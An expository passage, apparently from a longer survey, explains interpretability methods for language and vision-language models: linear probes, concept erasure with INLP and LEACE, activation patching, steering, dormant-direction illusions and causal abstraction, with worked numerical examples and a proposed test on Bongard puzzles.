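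None of this contradicts Merullo and colleagues' success in captioning images through a single matrix. Their matrix only had to be approximately right, and they trained it on captioned images. The misalignment limits how well such a connection generalizes beyond its training data. Gideoni and colleagues go further and argue that even a non-linear connection couldn't align images and text, because each contains information the other lacks. For example, the word "green" doesn't specify a shade. This missing detail would prevent anyone from reconstructing a picture from its caption, but a vision-language model mostly maps images to text, and it can map many shades to one word.

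Misalignment also seems to matter less for Bongard problems than for other tasks. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders. Versions tended to do better on BlindTest, Winoground and two other benchmarks when their encoder's grouping of images more closely matched the language model's grouping of the captions. On Bongard problems made of geometric shapes, the correlation was close to zero. We would expect this if the main difficulty in these problems is comparing images with one another, but also if all the models scored near chance.

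## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe and the model could be right about the same puzzles without the model using what the probe finds, because clear photographs could be easier for both. Similarly, a thermometer's reading predicts how many people are wearing coats, but moving the needle by hand wouldn't change that number.

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to change the part of the embedding that the probe reads, leave the rest alone, and see whether the model's answer changes as it should. They can remove that part, swap it between two inputs, or strengthen it.

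### Removing a direction

Suppose a probe's weights point in the direction d, a vector of length 1. The probe's reading of an embedding x is x · d, and subtracting that much of d removes it:

x′ = x − (x · d) d

For example, with d = (0.6, 0.8), a positive photograph at (2, 1) has a reading of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2d moves it to (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). A negative at (1, −2) has a reading of −1 and moves to (1.6, −1.2). Both readings are now 0, so this probe can't separate the photographs, and the components at right angles to d are unchanged. If the model's answers depended on this direction, they should get worse.

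One projection is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same distinction in another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a linear probe, projected out its directions, trained another on what remained, and continued until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), can delete hundreds of directions. Deleting that many might damage any model, so they also deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

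"Amnesic Probing" removed six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In this version of the test, the word was visible in the input, so the intact model scored about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always giving the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
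|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (grammatical roles) | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

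A probe could detect the start of a phrase far better than chance, but removing that information did not lower BERT's word-prediction accuracy. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered it by 32 points. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of removing it. Six is too few to establish much about a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a probe can detect information whose removal does not harm the model's predictions.

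The control matters most for dependency labels. BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, and deleting 738 random directions reduced accuracy to 12.3%. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead of visible ones, accuracy was 4.67% after either random or targeted deletion. These figures barely support Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that word prediction depends on dependency information.

The kind of mistake is also evidence. In the test with hidden words, removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, while random removal left it at 83.5%. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and", as we would expect if it had relied on the information that was removed.

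If removing information from a layer has no effect, we can draw a conclusion only about that layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last. Later layers can also rebuild the removed information. In the test with visible words, after the researchers removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 5.7 to 12.7 points less accurate.

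### What erasure guarantees and what it damages

INLP deletes more than it needs to. In the earlier puzzle about riding and repairing bicycles, the first number in each embedding records the setting and the second records the action. The riders, all outdoors, are at (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the repairers, all indoors, are at (−3, −1) and (−1, −1). If a probe reads the second number, projecting it out leaves (3, 0), (5, 0), (−3, 0) and (−1, 0). A new probe can still separate the groups by their setting, so INLP deletes the first number as well, leaving every embedding at (0, 0).

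*LEACE* (2023) introduces a more economical method, least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem: a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, on any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average embedding. Logistic regression minimises a loss of this kind. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. For two classes, its formula reduces to

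x′ = x − [w · (x − m) / (w · δ)] δ

where δ is the difference between the class averages, m is the overall average, and w is δ multiplied by the inverse of the embeddings' covariance matrix. For the bicycles, δ = (6, 2), m = (1, 0) and w = (0, 2), so the formula subtracts (3, 1) from each rider and adds it to each repairer. The riders move to (0, 0) and (2, 0), and so do the repairers.

LEACE has kept one of the two dimensions, but the new embeddings no longer show which photographs were taken outdoors. It erased the setting along with the action because the two always coincided in these four photographs. If a model had relied on the setting instead of the bicycles, erasing "riding" would still have ruined its answers. Fitting the erasure on photographs that show both activities in both settings would avoid erasing the setting too. SPLINCE, a later method described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*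 (2026), gives the same linear guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the embeddings and the labels of the main task.

LEACE's guarantee also has gaps. If the embeddings form the corners of a square, with dog or no dog on one axis and ball or no ball on the other, and the positives are the images with both or neither, then the two classes already have equal averages. LEACE would change nothing, though a non-linear language model could read the rule perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can help rank positives above negatives when the class averages are equal. If four positives score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and four negatives all score 0, both averages are 0, but a positive outranks a negative three times out of four.

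To erase part-of-speech information from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. The damage to word prediction peaked at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it stayed mild until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. The smaller edit is easier to interpret, since damage from removing 360 dimensions could have many causes.

Because LEACE changes little else in the embeddings, researchers can apply it in every layer, which stops later layers from rebuilding the property in linear form. In LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so a researcher who used only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

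### Swapping and steering

Removal predicts only that the answers will get worse. Activation patching allows a more specific prediction. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy a vector from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes to the one that the copied content implies. They can copy the whole vector or only its reading along one direction. To patch from input A into input B along d, they compute

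x_B′ = x_B + (x_A · d − x_B · d) d

With the same d as before, patching from the positive at (2, 1) into the negative at (1, −2) adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the negative, giving (2.8, 0.4). Its reading is now 2, the same as the positive's, and its component perpendicular to d is unchanged. If the model uses this direction, its answer should move towards "positive".

Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction, x′ = x + αd. Patching along a direction is the special case in which a second input sets α. Trying several values of α shows whether the preference for one answer rises steadily with α. A steady rise is harder to explain by general damage than a single wrong answer is. Steps of the same length in random directions should have much less effect, and unrelated answers should stay the same. The readings after steering also need to stay within the range that real photographs produce. If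 readings normally lie between −1 and 2, steering to a reading of 50 creates a vector unlike any the model has received, and the model's response reveals little about how it normally works.

### Interventions on vision-language models

Yoshida and colleagues ran a removal test on Qwen3-VL 8B by replacing its vectors at the image positions where a probe succeeded, with random positions as the control. The effect depended strongly on the layer. It was large late in the encoder and at the input to the language model, where accuracy on node shape fell by 52.0 points more than in the control. The difference was only 10.4 points in a middle layer of the language model, and there was none near the end. The probes still worked at the image positions in these later layers. Presumably, much of the information the model needed had moved to the text positions by then, and the copy that remained at the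 image positions could be decoded but no longer affected the answer. For the colour of an arrow, the difference was still 30.7 points in the middle layer, so when the information moves seems to depend on the property.

In flowcharts, the same intervention in the middle of the encoder reduced accuracy on node colour by 76.8 points more than the control. These large effects show that the model uses the vectors at those positions, but they don't show that it uses the probe's direction. The vectors around node A encode its colour, shape and label together, and the intervention deletes all three. A more specific test would be to replace only the part of each vector that the colour probe reads and check that answers about shape do not change.

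Veikherman and colleagues tried to make the model use more of the evidence instead of removing it. In both LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they increased the attention from every text position to the image positions containing the object in question. In each attention head, they added 2 to those image positions' scores before the softmax, which converts scores into weights. This multiplies their weights by e² ≈ 7.4 relative to all other positions. A head with 10% of its attention on the object would now have about 45% there.

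This change corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence, compared with 12% of the other errors. In one case, the model's answer changed from "wood" to "glass". It also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong. Adding 3 instead of 2 would have made 9.99% of them wrong, so they chose the weaker setting.

We would expect this twofold difference if VELens detects information that the model can use but often doesn't. The result is not conclusive, because the objects with detectable evidence may simply be larger or clearer, and so easier to recognise once the model attends to them. Comparing objects of similar size and clarity would help rule this out. About three quarters of the errors with evidence also remained after the intervention, so too little attention to the object can't be the whole explanation. As with Yoshida and colleagues' test, the intervention affects everything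 the model encodes about the object, and the researchers had to specify the object's location.

### Dormant pathways

Testing a single direction avoids this problem but creates another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can produce exactly the predicted answer even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input. It turns the input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

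output = 2 × (second number) + (third number)

The first number has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The output therefore depends only on the third number.

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the useless number with the dormant one. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the network used this direction to carry its input. A linear probe along the same direction would also recover the input perfectly, and steering along it would change the output proportionally. All three tests succeed, but the patch works only by giving the second number a value it never normally has.

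Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says John gave milk to someone, the model completes it with "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction inside one layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) so that patching it would reverse the information about name order. The patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. Patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, made the preference slightly stronger. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

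A direction trained on the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, did better. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after the same kind of check. Makelov and colleagues consider this direction faithful to the model's computation, so they don't reject patching itself, but they recommend further evidence about how a patch works.

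Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The small network partly supports the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the working one, so the distinction there depends on the choice of coordinates. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

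Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a simpler check that compares the effect of patching part of a vector with the effect of patching the whole vector. They prove that if the parts are at right angles to each other, their separate effects add up to approximately the effect of the whole, to first order. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the vector moves the answer in the opposite direction.

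Changing a vector along one direction can move a model's answer further than replacing the whole vector, and much of this excess comes from how researchers choose the direction. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, a direction trained to make the new answer as probable as possible moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole vector did. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole vector removed most of the excess at the last state before the output.

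The check would flag GPT-2's MLP direction, but it would also flag the residual-stream direction, since patching the whole residual stream reduced the preference by only 123.6%. It would flag nothing in the small network, because patching the illusory direction and patching the whole hidden layer both raise the output from 1 to 5. The comparison catches exaggerated effects, but researchers still need to test separately for dormant directions.

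### When the map is too flexible

Sutter and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem for causal abstraction, which treats a network as an implementation of a simpler algorithm. To test such a claim, researchers need a map specifying which part of the network's state represents each variable in the algorithm. They then swap that part between inputs and compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. Sutter and colleagues argue that almost any algorithm will pass this test if the map can be any non-linear function.

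The reason resembles the problem with unlimited probes. A sufficiently flexible map can identify each input from its vector and assign that input any value of any variable. It can also make each swap produce a vector for which the network happens to give the predicted output. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only needs to be able to produce the different answers.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. The conclusion then depends on a specific assumption, that the network encodes its variables linearly, which other evidence can support or undermine. But Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that even a linear map sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy, and may "learn the task" itself.

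A stronger reply is to choose the direction without looking at the intervention's results. The difference between two class averages, for example, depends only on the embeddings and their labels, so nobody can tune it to produce the desired answers. It also largely avoids dormant pathways, because it has no component along directions in which the classes don't differ, so patching along it can't activate those directions. However, the averages may differ mainly in something irrelevant, such as the scenery.

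### A test on Bongard puzzles

The centroid probe provides a direction of this kind for every Bongard puzzle. Researchers could test it on Phi-3.5-vision with the Bongard-OpenWorld puzzles, which have both a positive and a negative query. They should intervene on the vectors that leave the projector, since everything the language model learns about the query photograph passes through them. The steps would be:

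1. Pool the projected vectors of each of the twelve examples and average them by group. Let d be the difference between the two group averages, scaled to length 1, and check that a centroid probe still works at this stage.
2. Measure Phi's preference between "cat_1" and "cat_2" in log-odds, so that a bias towards one label doesn't hide smaller changes. Swap the two labels in half the puzzles.
3. Shift all the vectors xᵢ of the query photograph by the same amount, so that their average q has a chosen reading s:

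xᵢ′ = xᵢ + (s − q · d) d

4. Repeat this for several values of s. The reading halfway between the two groups removes the distinction, the reading of the opposite query swaps it, and the values in between test for a graded change.
5. As a control, make shifts of the same length along directions computed after exchanging three positive examples with three negative ones.

Replacing all of the query's projected vectors with those of the opposite query is the same as putting the other photograph in the prompt. Researchers can therefore measure the largest change to expect by running the prompt with each photograph and comparing the answers. A shift along d that moved the preference more than swapping the photographs does would be suspect.

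They would also need extra queries that break any pattern in the background, such as a rider in a stable yard when most of the riding examples show fields. The results would then favour different conclusions:

| Conclusion | Probe on queries that break the pattern | Effect of shifting the query along d |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | Still accurate | The preference follows the shift step by step, much more than in the control |
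| Encoded and unused | Still accurate | No more than in the control |
| Decodable only by accident | At chance or below | No more than in the control, or removal improves the answers to these queries |

An improvement after removal would mean that the model had relied on the same misleading background as the probe. The conclusion "encoded and unused" would need the most caution, because Phi might extract the rule from a few patches that a uniform shift barely changes, or from a non-linear encoding that the shift leaves intact. If putting the other photograph in the prompt didn't change the preference either, the problem would be broader, because Phi would be making no effective use of the query at all.

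Researchers would learn the most from this test by running it with both of the prompt layouts on which Phi scored 59.0% and 79.4%. The projected vectors are the same for both layouts. If the shift changed Phi's preference strongly with the better layout and hardly at all with the worse one, the difference could only come from how the language model uses those vectors.
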